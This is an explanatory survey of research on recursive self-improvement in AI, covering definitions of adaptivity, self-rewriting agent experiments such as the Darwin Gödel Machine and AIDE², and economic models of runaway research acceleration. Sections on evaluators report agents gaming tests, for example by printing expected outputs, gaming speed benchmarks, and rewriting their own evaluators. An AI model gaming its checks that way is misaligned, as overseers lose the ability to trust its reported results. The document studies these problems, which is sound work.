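In ordinary training, $V$ is the error. Suppose it starts at 10, can't fall below zero, and drops by at least 2 whenever the system switches from one mode of learning to another. The system can then switch at most five times. Ran concludes that a system able to keep switching forever, under fixed internal rules and without noise or an outside schedule, can't be reduced to one falling quantity.

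The argument depends on his assumption that each switch uses up a definite amount of $V$. Without something like it, every system would meet the definition, because a constant $V$ always satisfies the inequality. The limit on switches may not matter much in practice, since a learner that could make a million of them would be adaptive enough for most purposes.

Ran's evidence is a small simulation. Two fast variables behave differently depending on slowly changing parameters, and a "badness" score rises when the system freezes, gets trapped in a cycle or shows too little variety. The parameters start to move once enough badness has built up. The system got stuck in one mode when the parameters could only move in directions that lowered a single scalar, but it kept switching between quiet and oscillating behaviour after Ran added a rotating push. The system had no task to learn, so the simulation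 can't show that switching helps learning. Ran also chose the ingredients of the badness score, so it is debatable how far the system itself determined that it needed to change.

A heating system on a steadily cold day also switches on and off indefinitely under fixed rules, so it essentially meets Ran's definition without learning anything. A child doesn't meet the definition, if we read it strictly, because noise and outside events help drive her development. For example, she may start learning to read because school has begun.

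*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) looks for a different structure, a system's ability to model itself. It starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's argument that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. To reproduce itself, such a machine needs working parts and a description of them that it can copy. The paper proposes a similar threshold for self-improvement, which it calls introspection. A program crosses this threshold if it can simulate itself, evaluate the result and modify its own code.

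They base this on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. For any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its transformed version. They write their self-improving program $\omega$ as:

$$\varphi_\omega \simeq \varphi_{M(V(f_T(\omega)))}$$

The function $f_T$ simulates the program for at most $T$ steps, $V$ evaluates the result, $M$ modifies the code, and $\simeq$ means that two programs always give the same outputs. Read literally, the equation describes a program whose modified version behaves exactly as the original does, which would be no improvement. The argument instead requires a program that outputs a modified version of its own code, and a standard corollary of Kleene's theorem shows that such programs exist.

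Zhang and colleagues conjecture that, in their formal model, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it begins with this structure. For complete self-modification, it needs a description from which it could rebuild every part of itself. Their proofs concern the formal model, and they add that the structure doesn't guarantee better performance.

For real language models, Zhang and colleagues rely on other people's experiments, which they read as evidence of only "quasi-introspection". The results conflict. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it. In another, researchers tested 21 models and found no sign that they had special access to themselves. Zhang and colleagues also cite the lack of evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights. The self-rewriting experiments described earlier weaken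 that point, at least for research models, because the largest model improved slightly without a complete description of itself.

A complete self-description may matter for a system that has to replace every part of itself, but it is a poor test of adaptivity. A program of a few dozen lines could have the structure the conjecture requires by copying its own code, changing one character, running both versions for a second and keeping the faster one. No human could meet this requirement, because nobody can write out a complete description of their own brain, let alone rebuild it.

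### Testing whether the system learns better

A second survey called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which Hao Wu and colleagues published in September 2026, uses three criteria: better performance on tasks, retention of existing abilities, and an improved procedure for making further updates. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper about robots, shows why better performance and a better procedure need separate tests. Let $J$ measure performance, and let $P(L_0)$ be the learner that procedure $P$ produces from a starting learner $L_0$. The learner has improved if

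$$J(L') > J(L)$$

and the procedure has improved if

$$J(P'(L_0)) > J(P(L_0))$$

with the same resources on both sides.

Suppose a robot's success rate at grasping objects rises from 60% to 80%. The robot has improved at grasping, but it may not have become better at learning. To check, researchers could take two identical copies of the robot as it was before training and train each for ten hours, one with the old learning procedure and the other with the new one. If the new procedure reliably produces the better robot, the learning procedure has improved. Researchers would also need to test whether the robot keeps its earlier skills, since new learning can overwrite old, as it did in SEAL.

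Tests of whether a system is adaptive have the most experimental support of all the proposed criteria. Hao Wu and colleagues find that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. The researchers don't find that existing studies establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

So far, few studies have tested whether a system's improvement procedure has itself improved. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies whose authors described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed a better improver, but only four of those 26 compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with equal budgets. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reserves the highest of its four levels of evidence for such comparisons.

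A system can pass the test without being adaptive. If an engineer searches for a better learning rate, training with the new rate may produce a better model from the same start, even though it was the engineer who decided to search. The test can also be applied to people. Nobody can copy a child, but Chen and colleagues also accept random assignment from a stated set of starting points. A school could teach a study method devised by one pupil to a random half of its pupils, then compare how much the two groups learned in the next term.

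### Five separate questions

These tests conflict mainly because each one combines several questions. As Gong and colleagues note, a change can last longer without going deeper or needing less human help. Adaptivity is easier to judge with five questions:

1. **Does the change persist?** It has to affect what the system does after the current task has ended.
2. **Did the system initiate it?** A researcher's instruction or a fixed schedule doesn't count.
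3. **Does it reach the learning process?** The change has to affect how or what the system learns later, as well as what it knows now.
4. **Does it generalise?** It should help with tasks other than the ones that prompted it.
5. **Can it alter the standard of success?** The system may be able to revise the evaluator or the goal as well as its own performance.

By the definition of adaptivity used so far, a system is adaptive only if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes. The fourth question is about how useful the change is, and the fifth about whether self-improvement is bounded or open-ended.

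| Case | Persists | System initiates it | Reaches the learning process | Generalises | Can alter the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No |
| Recommender retrained daily | Yes | No, engineers set the schedule | Only indirectly, by influencing the clicks it trains on | To new users and products on the same site | No |
| Chatbot with memory | Yes, while it keeps loading its notes | Sometimes, if it decides what to save | Rarely, for example through a note on how to take notes | Mostly to later chats with the same user | No |
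| Self-editing language model | Yes in SelfWrite, but not in self-rewriting | No, researchers asked for the edits | Slightly, because SelfWrite passed on editing programs | To new mathematics problems; other subjects untested | No |
| Human child | Yes | Often | Yes, learning to read changes how she learns other things | Yes | Partly, since she can give up a goal but not choose what hurts |
| Laboratory as a whole | Yes | Yes, mostly through its staff | Yes | Yes | Yes, it can replace its benchmarks |

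Initiative is the hardest of the five to judge. Suppose an engineer programs the recommender to retrain whenever its accuracy falls by 5%. The system determines when it retrains, but only by applying the engineer's rule. It therefore helps to ask separately who decides whether to change, what to change and how. In the self-editing experiments, researchers decided that the model should change and get better at mathematics, while the model decided how to edit its weights. A child who gets bored with drawing and asks for a guitar has decided for herself both to change and what to learn, even if a teacher then shows her how to practise.

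Initiative also has the least experimental support. Researchers can check persistence by restarting the system, generalisation by giving it new tasks, and a change to the learning process by comparing procedures from the same starting point, but none of the published criteria comes with a comparable experiment for initiative. The potion-brewing game is probably the closest, because nobody paid the players to learn new recipes. To test adaptivity directly, researchers could give a system the ability to alter its own training, leave it with varied work and no instruction to improve, and see what it changed. They would still have to rule out that its earlier training had taught it to make such changes on a schedule.

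Chen and colleagues count 14 studies in which the system changed its own evaluator, scoring rubric or tests. Eight of those studies reported no fixed outside reference for the changes. Without one, a rising score may only mean that the evaluation has become easier to pass.

### A new regime or a type of design?

The answer to most of the five questions is yes for a child, but a new technological regime doesn't begin with each generation of children. For an AI laboratory in 1990, the answer to all five could have been yes. Its researchers changed their methods on their own initiative, applied what they learned to new problems and replaced benchmarks that had stopped being useful. The tests therefore identify a type of learner that existed long before modern AI.

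The proposed formulas don't establish a regime change either. Ran requires the system's internal rules to stay fixed while it switches between modes, so his "regime switching" is almost the opposite of a change in the rules that govern how a process develops. Kriuk supports his case with compilers, databases and operating systems, which took over decisions that programmers and users once had to make. Those were valuable improvements, but people still decided how to improve compilers.

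A laboratory would enter a new regime if useful changes started to come mostly through its AI systems instead of its staff, and this changed what limits its progress. To check, the researchers could stop choosing the changes and see whether useful ones kept coming at the same rate.

A laboratory as a whole could be adaptive even if no single model in it were. Its AI systems might take over nearly all its research decisions while each model still learned by a fixed rule that other models had chosen for it. People would then no longer decide how the laboratory's models learn.

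## Experiments on whether improved systems improve themselves better

An agent that has rewritten its own code may solve more problems than its predecessor without being any better at the next rewrite. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) calls the rate at which a version of an agent produces stronger descendants its "meta-productivity", and notes that a version that scores well may produce weak descendants. A rising test score doesn't show that meta-productivity has risen, because a fixed improver can also produce better and better agents for a while.

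To test whether an improved system is better at making improvements, researchers can give the original and improved versions identical copies of a fresh agent and equal budgets, then score the results on hidden tests, as described earlier. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits a model's training data, scaffold and weights, and also revises its own rules for choosing edits. In the comparison that Chen and colleagues pick out in their audit, the original improver raised its copy's score by 4.9 points, and the improver with revised rules raised the other copy's score by 7.2 points.

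Each condition prevents a different error in the comparison. If the improvers had worked on their own code instead of a fresh agent, the improved one would have been at a disadvantage because the easiest gains in its code had already been made. With a larger budget, it could have won by trying more edits, and with visible tests, it could have fitted its edits to the answers.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

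The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, starts with one coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but can pick any agent in the archive. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code to produce a child. The child then takes a test of ten tasks, followed by 50 more if it can still edit code, and the most promising agents take up to 200. Children that can no longer edit code don't enter the archive.

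The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The gains came from fairly mundane inventions, such as letting the agent view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and having it make several attempts and ask a second model to choose the best. These inventions also helped with a newer model. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench problems, while the original agent solved 19%.

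*Darwin Gödel Machine* also reports tests with parts of the system removed. In one version, the original agent wrote every change, so the improver stayed fixed as the agents improved. This version's gains came early and then tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is indirect evidence that the evolved agents were better improvers, because after a few rounds the two improvers were working on different agents. Another version had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, so one bad edit made later progress harder. The archive helped because the path to the best agent included two dips, where a child scored worse than its parent.

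The underlying model's weights, the benchmark, the archive's rules and the method of choosing parents all stayed fixed throughout. The researchers also assumed that an agent better at coding tasks would be better at rewriting itself. This is reasonable, since rewriting an agent is a coding task, but it means they used the benchmark score as a proxy for skill at self-rewriting. STOP, a forerunner by Zelikman and colleagues, scored its improver by the quality of the solutions it generated, but had no comparable archive to branch from.

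### Moving the improver to a new subject

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested self-improvement on tasks other than coding. Some of them had built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a handwritten step to turn failure logs into instructions for the next edit. They pointed out that the system could not change this step. A hyperagent combines the code that does the task and the code that makes improvements in one program, and can rewrite both.

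The hyperagents practised on two tasks, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a simulated robot. The researchers then froze the resulting improvers and gave each one 50 rounds to produce a better grader for Olympiad mathematics. The original improver typically made no gains, and improvers that a customised Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved on the same two practice tasks made almost none. The hyperagents' improvers made large gains, and in a further check the researchers traced nearly all of the benefit to the improver rather than to task skills transferred with it.

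This is better evidence than a rising score that the improver got better, but the starting point makes that evidence look stronger than it is. The original grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so an improver that had learned to check formats could make a large gain before it improved the grading itself. The researchers conclude that skill at improving can transfer between subjects, and that self-accelerating improvement remains unproven.

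### AIDE²

According to iCompaas, the company Weco published a scale called "4 Levels of Recursive Self-Improvement" in July 2026 and, four days later, announced its system AIDE² as "The First Evidence of Recursive Self-Improvement". Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published the full account in September, in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model to reach a target, with a fixed budget for each task. In the outer loop, another agent reads the results and rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the rewritten agent's average score on hidden data beats the best so far. In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human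 work, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system kept two and four rewrites.

The improvements held up on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat Weco's production agent on all four, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. It did better than the version from step 47 on two and worse on the other two. Much of the redesign cut costs. The original agent put its full history into many of its prompts, while the final one used a short summary, which made a typical prompt about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks and left money for more attempts.

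But Weco's production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all 99 rewrites and did not change during those eight days. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite became the code that the next round edited. By the stricter standard that the improver itself must improve, "first evidence" overstates the result, since the run resembles the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent made every change.

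Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate experiment on the improver, which they call the ignition test. They had two improvers work on copies of the step-47 agent for 50 steps, with three runs each. One improver was the step-47 agent itself, and the other was the production agent that had discovered it. The average final score was 0.780 with the step-47 agent as improver and 0.782 with the production agent. Runs with the step-47 agent got near their final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the production agent. That difference would matter if it were real, but the researchers consider three runs per improver too few to tell.

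Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview, uses its own four-step scale, which helps put this result in context. A system first makes lasting improvements, then runs the loop by itself within set limits, then becomes better at making the next improvement, and finally does so robustly and under control. According to the overview, systems have reached the first two steps, but public evidence for the third is insufficient.

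### From one better improver to a series

That verdict slightly understates the wider evidence. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, four studies gave both improvers the same starting point and the same budget. Three found the updated improver better, and one had mixed results. So a round of self-improvement can produce a better improver, at least on tasks that a computer can score.

Few experiments test whether improvers keep getting better over several generations. In *RSIFlow* (2026), successive versions of an improver each worked on the same initial agent, and the later versions did better. The underlying model also made a large difference. On a coding benchmark, the system improved by 12.8% between the third and fifth rounds with one model, and by 6.1% and 4.3% with two others. Some of the skill at improving therefore came from the underlying model, which the loop did not change.

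Even a long series of wins on fresh agents wouldn't guarantee acceleration. A fresh agent still has easy faults to fix, but in a real loop, the difficulty of finding further improvements may grow faster than the improver's ability.

### How often agents change the way a model learns

The loops so far mostly rewrote scaffolds. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that if self-improvement is to compound, most of the compounding must come from better training algorithms, because every later training run inherits them. They gave AI agents ten research projects, each with a working training or model-building procedure to improve in four hours on one chip. They then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluator the agent could not access.

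On their scale, 0.1 is the score of the project's original code and 1 is a perfect result. The 29 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort averaged 0.166, and the best averaged 0.250. More than 40% of all attempts scored below the original code.

A language model sorted the submissions by what they changed. Of the 263 it could classify, 141 changed only how the run went, such as its length, its hyperparameters or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, by altering the objective, the training signal, the update rule or the data. These 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141. When Chi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from lowest to highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%.

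The gap in scores doesn't prove that changing the algorithm caused the better results, since stronger systems also made such changes more often. Some of the best submissions would also be of little use to a successor. In a task about reinforcement learning on puzzle boards, several agents reached a perfect score by generating boards, working out the best moves and training the model to copy them. This solved the puzzle without producing a better way to do reinforcement learning. Leaving out this task narrows the gap to 0.182 versus 0.128.

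AI4AI-Bench measures a skill that a recursive loop would need, but nobody used the improved code to train the agents that wrote it. Most of the models in the tasks were also small. The results date from August 2026, and newer agents may change learning algorithms more often.

### Why the evaluator limits the loop

All of these loops keep changes that raise a score, and a change can raise a score without making the system better. Suppose ten of a hundred coding tasks have tests so weak that a program can pass by printing the expected output. An agent that solves 50 of the other tasks can reach 60 by using this trick on those ten. If it saves the trick in its own code, its descendants start with that trick.

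Recursion makes the problem worse, because a loop that selects improvers by their descendants' scores will favour improvers that are good at finding such tricks. A comparison of two improvers on the same faulty tests would then rank the one better at gaming the tests as the better improver. Researchers have known about score-gaming since at least 1981, when, according to Huxiu, a rule in Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO earned a near-maximum rating by adding its name to other rules' discoveries.

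AIDE² hides its selection data from the agents it grades, and this seems to have reduced gaming. After the run, Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips, then checked whether the code was still faster inside a real training program. The original agent gamed the measure in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%. Weco's production agent did so in 39%, only three more cases than the final agent.

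The system could still affect its own evaluation, however. One task had a faulty scoring script, in which a single failed test case made all the others crash, and the final agent included a patch that fixed this. The repair was sensible, and Srikanth and colleagues note that the system mended the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But such a repair can also raise an agent's score without making it a better researcher, so the results on the four outside benchmarks are more convincing than the rise from 0.703 to 0.778.

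Even an evaluator that nobody can game limits what a loop can improve. Tan and colleagues looked at 55 self-improvement loops in 22 fields and found that 53 relied on executable tests, exact answers, simulations or the reproduction of a known result. They found none in history or philosophy, where an expert would have to judge the results, although models do well on exam questions in those subjects. Much of a researcher's skill, such as deciding which question is worth a month of work, is also hard to score automatically. A loop that selects only for measurable gains may not make the improver any better at these skills.

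### The price of checking

Checking also takes a lot of computation. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) compares how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) agents used to improve themselves, including failed attempts, with how many they used on actual tasks. The agents worked through a sequence of tasks with the model's weights fixed, and could learn only from tasks they had finished. As a simple alternative, one agent only revised a short note about its recent failures, without testing whether the new note was better.

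The table gives the results for one of the two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 89 tasks in a computer terminal.

| Method | Tasks solved | Total tokens (millions) | Tokens spent on improvement, relative to tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 69.7% | 186 | 0% |
| ReasoningBank (stores lessons in a memory) | 69.7% | 199 | 5% |
| Simple notes | 78.7% | 215 | 0.1% |
| RRSI (rewrites the scaffold, with limits on overfitting) | 74.2% | 606 | 223% |
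| Meta-Harness (rewrites the scaffold) | 77.5% | 763 | 314% |
| EvoSkill (searches for reusable skills) | 71.9% | 899 | 393% |

Across both models and two sets of tasks, the simple notes did at least as well as the three elaborate methods at the bottom of the table and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. Checking accounted for 75% to 94% of the tokens those three methods used for improvement. In the test shown here, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to re-test its existing versions and 182 million to do the 89 tasks. Between 24% and 53% of the three methods' improvement tokens went to changes that no later task used.

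These sequences were short, which puts methods that use many tokens at the start at a disadvantage. Meta-Harness used about 30 million fewer tokens on the tasks than the simple notes did, but about 578 million more on improvement. If it stopped improving and kept saving tokens at the same rate, the savings would offset the extra tokens after about 19 such sequences, or 1,700 tasks. A company with millions of users would reach that number quickly, but a small team might not. The two methods differed in accuracy by one task.

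Some researchers are trying to test new versions less often. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes ELITE, a November 2026 system in which an agent tries several changes to its code, reads the code, and merges the compatible changes without running every version on benchmark tasks. People still needed a benchmark to find out that this had worked. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, ELITE scored 85.6%, compared with 86.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and its improvement process took about a ninth of the time.

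Comparing improvers costs far more than comparing agents, because each data point is a whole run of self-improvement. The ignition test took six runs of 50 steps, and each working rewrite was graded on the full set of research tasks. At the end, the averages differed by 0.002. Srikanth and colleagues write that a conclusive version, with more runs and outside benchmarks for every final agent, would be prohibitively expensive.

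## When gains in AI research feed on themselves

AI progress can keep speeding up without more people or chips only if AI gets better at research faster than the remaining discoveries get harder. In 2026, several researchers tried to define this condition precisely and check it against data.

### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues build their model around algorithmic efficiency, $A$, which rises when it takes less computing power to train an AI model to a given standard. If a new method halves the computing power required, $A$ doubles. By their figures, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

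Let $A$ be efficiency and $\dot A$ the speed at which it improves, so its growth rate is $\dot A/A$. Progress accelerates if this rate rises as $A$ rises, while human labour and computing power stay fixed. For that to happen, a 1% rise in $A$ has to raise $\dot A$ by more than 1%. Economists call the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another an elasticity, written $\varepsilon$, so progress accelerates when the total elasticity of $\dot A$ with respect to $A$ exceeds 1.

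Efficiency affects further progress by two routes. One is self-feedback, meaning that past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. The other runs through the capability of AI models, $C$: more efficient training produces more capable models, which then do more of the research. To get the strength of a route with several steps, multiply the elasticities along it. For example, if a 1% rise in $A$ raises $C$ by 2%, and each 1% rise in $C$ raises $\dot A$ by 0.3%, the capability loop has a strength of 0.6. Adding the two routes gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

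$$\underbrace{\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}_{\text{self-feedback}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\text{capability loop}} > 1$$

If self-feedback is 0.5, a capability loop of 0.6 is enough to make the growth rate rise over time, because the sum is 1.1, which is above 1. With a loop of 0.4, the sum is 0.9. AI then still helps with research, but the growth rate falls over time unless the laboratory adds people or chips. A sum of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth.

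The condition can hold for a while and then fail, because the elasticities may change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's use of computing power by a factor of a hundred, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. AI can then save at most another 0.5 units until it learns to improve the other process.

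### Where the 15% threshold comes from

Nobody can yet measure the capability loop directly, so Cunningham and colleagues break it into parts. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort $R$. AI capability then speeds up progress only by raising $R$. Subtracting self-feedback from both sides of the condition and dividing by what is left on the right gives:

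$$\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}}_{\text{return to research}} \cdot\; \varepsilon_{R,C} \cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The return to research is the percentage growth in efficiency for each 1% of growth in research effort, when progress is steady. Efficiency, laboratories' staff and their computing power for experiments have all roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The last term, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is about 6.5, based on data on how models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with training compute. At that value, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score.

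The middle term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the one with almost no evidence. This term must be above $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, for the product to exceed 1. This is the earlier requirement that each extra point raise research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. The 9% gain per point mentioned earlier compounds to about fourfold over 16 points.

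That estimate could be too high or too low. The fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, and because labour is only one input to research, a gain in engineers' productivity overstates the gain in research effort. But the average may mask a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last nine of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 15%, which is at the threshold.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates and use the one in which efficiency triples each year. The table shows the threshold recalculated for the others, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

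| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | The whole training process | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | The whole training process | 2.10 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, the same 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. How much this growth matters depends on what fraction of research spending goes to running such models, which no company has published.

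In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". That caution seems right because one plausible change to the inputs reverses the answer.

### A reproduction number for research

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences approaches the same problem in the way physicists describe a chain reaction. His reproduction number measures how much further improvement each improvement brings about, much as the uranium pile's number measured new fissions:

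$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Burtsev measures AI's research capability, $x$, by how much cheaper it has become to complete a fixed set of tasks. The gain, $a$, is how strongly an increase in $x$ would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. The share transmitted, $\chi$, is the part of that gain that reaches a successor, described earlier as operational closure. The hardening of the frontier, $\sigma$, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. Gains grow from one round to the next if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

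Suppose the gain is 5 and the hardening is $\sigma = 2/(1-x)$, where $x$ is 0 today and 1 at the limit of current methods. The hardening today is then 2. If only 30% of the potential gain reaches the next system, perhaps because engineers can't review all the code that AI writes, then:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{0.3 \times 5}{2} = 0.75$$

If the laboratory improves its review process so that 60% gets through, $\mathcal{R}$ doubles to 1.5, even though the models are no better than before. Amplification then lasts only until $x$ reaches one third, where the hardening has risen to 3 and $\mathcal{R}$ is back to 1. Past that point, each gain leads to a smaller one. A new architecture could raise the limit and start another episode, so Burtsev doesn't treat it as a final ceiling on AI.

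A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold by reorganising its work, without releasing a better model. It could also fall back below the threshold if AI produced ideas faster than the laboratory could test them.

Burtsev calls his condition closely related to that of Cunningham and colleagues. Neither paper spells out how the two correspond, but if improvements take effect without delay, a few lines are enough to show it. Let $x$ be the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, $\ln A$. The speed of progress in $x$ is then $\dot A/A$, the growth rate in the economists' model. In Burtsev's model, a small rise in $x$ changes the logarithm of that speed at the rate

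$$\chi a - \sigma$$

while in the economists' model the rate is

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} - (1 - \varepsilon_{\dot A,A})$$

The two expressions match if $\chi a$ is the capability loop and $\sigma$ is 1 minus self-feedback. So $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 exactly when self-feedback and the capability loop add up to more than 1. In the earlier example, with self-feedback of 0.5 and a loop of 0.6, the hardening $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.2. With the calibration's central figures, $\mathcal{R}$ is about 0.56.

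### Fast progress without amplification, and the reverse

In Burtsev's basic model, more chips or staff speed up research without changing $\mathcal{R}$. Feedback well below the threshold can also speed up research substantially. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.5 and a laboratory keeps adding staff and chips at its usual rate, each gain leads to another half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on, for a total of twice the original gain. Progress eventually runs at twice the speed it would have had without AI's help, but it does not keep speeding up. METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress doubled is therefore compatible with an $\mathcal{R}$ well below 1.

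Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback and assumed what levels of capability would count as AGI and as artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human ability. He set the no-feedback case so that AGI arrives in 24 years, in line with expert surveys.

| Feedback | Gain $a$ | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| $\mathcal{R}$ always below 1 | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
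| $\mathcal{R}$ slightly above 1 for a time | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| $\mathcal{R}$ far above 1 for a time | 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

These dates follow from assumed numbers and aren't forecasts, but they show that feedback can bring superintelligence forward by more than 20 years without ever amplifying itself. In the third row, $\mathcal{R}$ falls back below 1 well before AGI, but the progress made by then brings both dates much closer.

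Self-amplification can also begin too slowly for anyone to notice. An improvement in research ability has to go through experiments, training and testing before it helps with the next one. An advantage can't grow by more than a factor of $\mathcal{R}$ per round, however much research a laboratory does. If a round takes six months and $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.05, the advantage grows by at most about 10% a year, which would be hard to see in benchmark scores.

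Data from one company might not show that the threshold has been crossed. Laboratories hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and use each other's models. Suppose one unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 more units at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory would amplify its gains on its own, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

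### How quickly easy gains run out

It is difficult to measure how much harder further progress becomes as AI research advances, but experiments with agents give some idea. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches but is not much help after that.

Cunningham and colleagues report a test that fits this picture, in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and returns to spending on them fell much more slowly.

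The curve for the agents comes from a single run. It also shows what happens when a laboratory spends more on the same agent, not when the agent improves. A more capable agent could find improvements that this one can't. The result is therefore good evidence that running more of today's agents wouldn't be enough for acceleration, but weaker evidence against acceleration driven by better models.

### Better researchers or more of them

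The number of AI researchers and their ability affect progress differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

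He instead divides research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same computing power over more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both to improve fast enough, and rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

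The tasks left to humans can limit research output quite tightly. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well research tasks can replace one another, AI that could do half of them would raise output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. If AI could do 90% of them, the limit would be about 370-fold. The limit can keep rising even if AI never takes over the last task, so acceleration doesn't require full automation.

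For each kind of progress, Tadepalli estimates a return, meaning how many times the benefit doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each return has to exceed 1.

| Kind of progress | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them. Acceleration never occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Like the results in the threshold table above, these depend heavily on the speed of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that speed vary widely.

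This result and the 9% estimate are compatible. The 9% is an average over recent models, while Tadepalli calculates whether progress would accelerate in the long run if recent trends continued. Feedback could be too weak now and become strong enough later. But his model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power they need for experiments, so 49% isn't an overall probability of self-sustaining acceleration.

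### Would research run short of chips?

AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. If chips and researchers are substitutes, a laboratory can make up for a shortage of chips by designing experiments more carefully and running fewer of them. If they are complements, extra researchers soon have no chips to run their experiments on.

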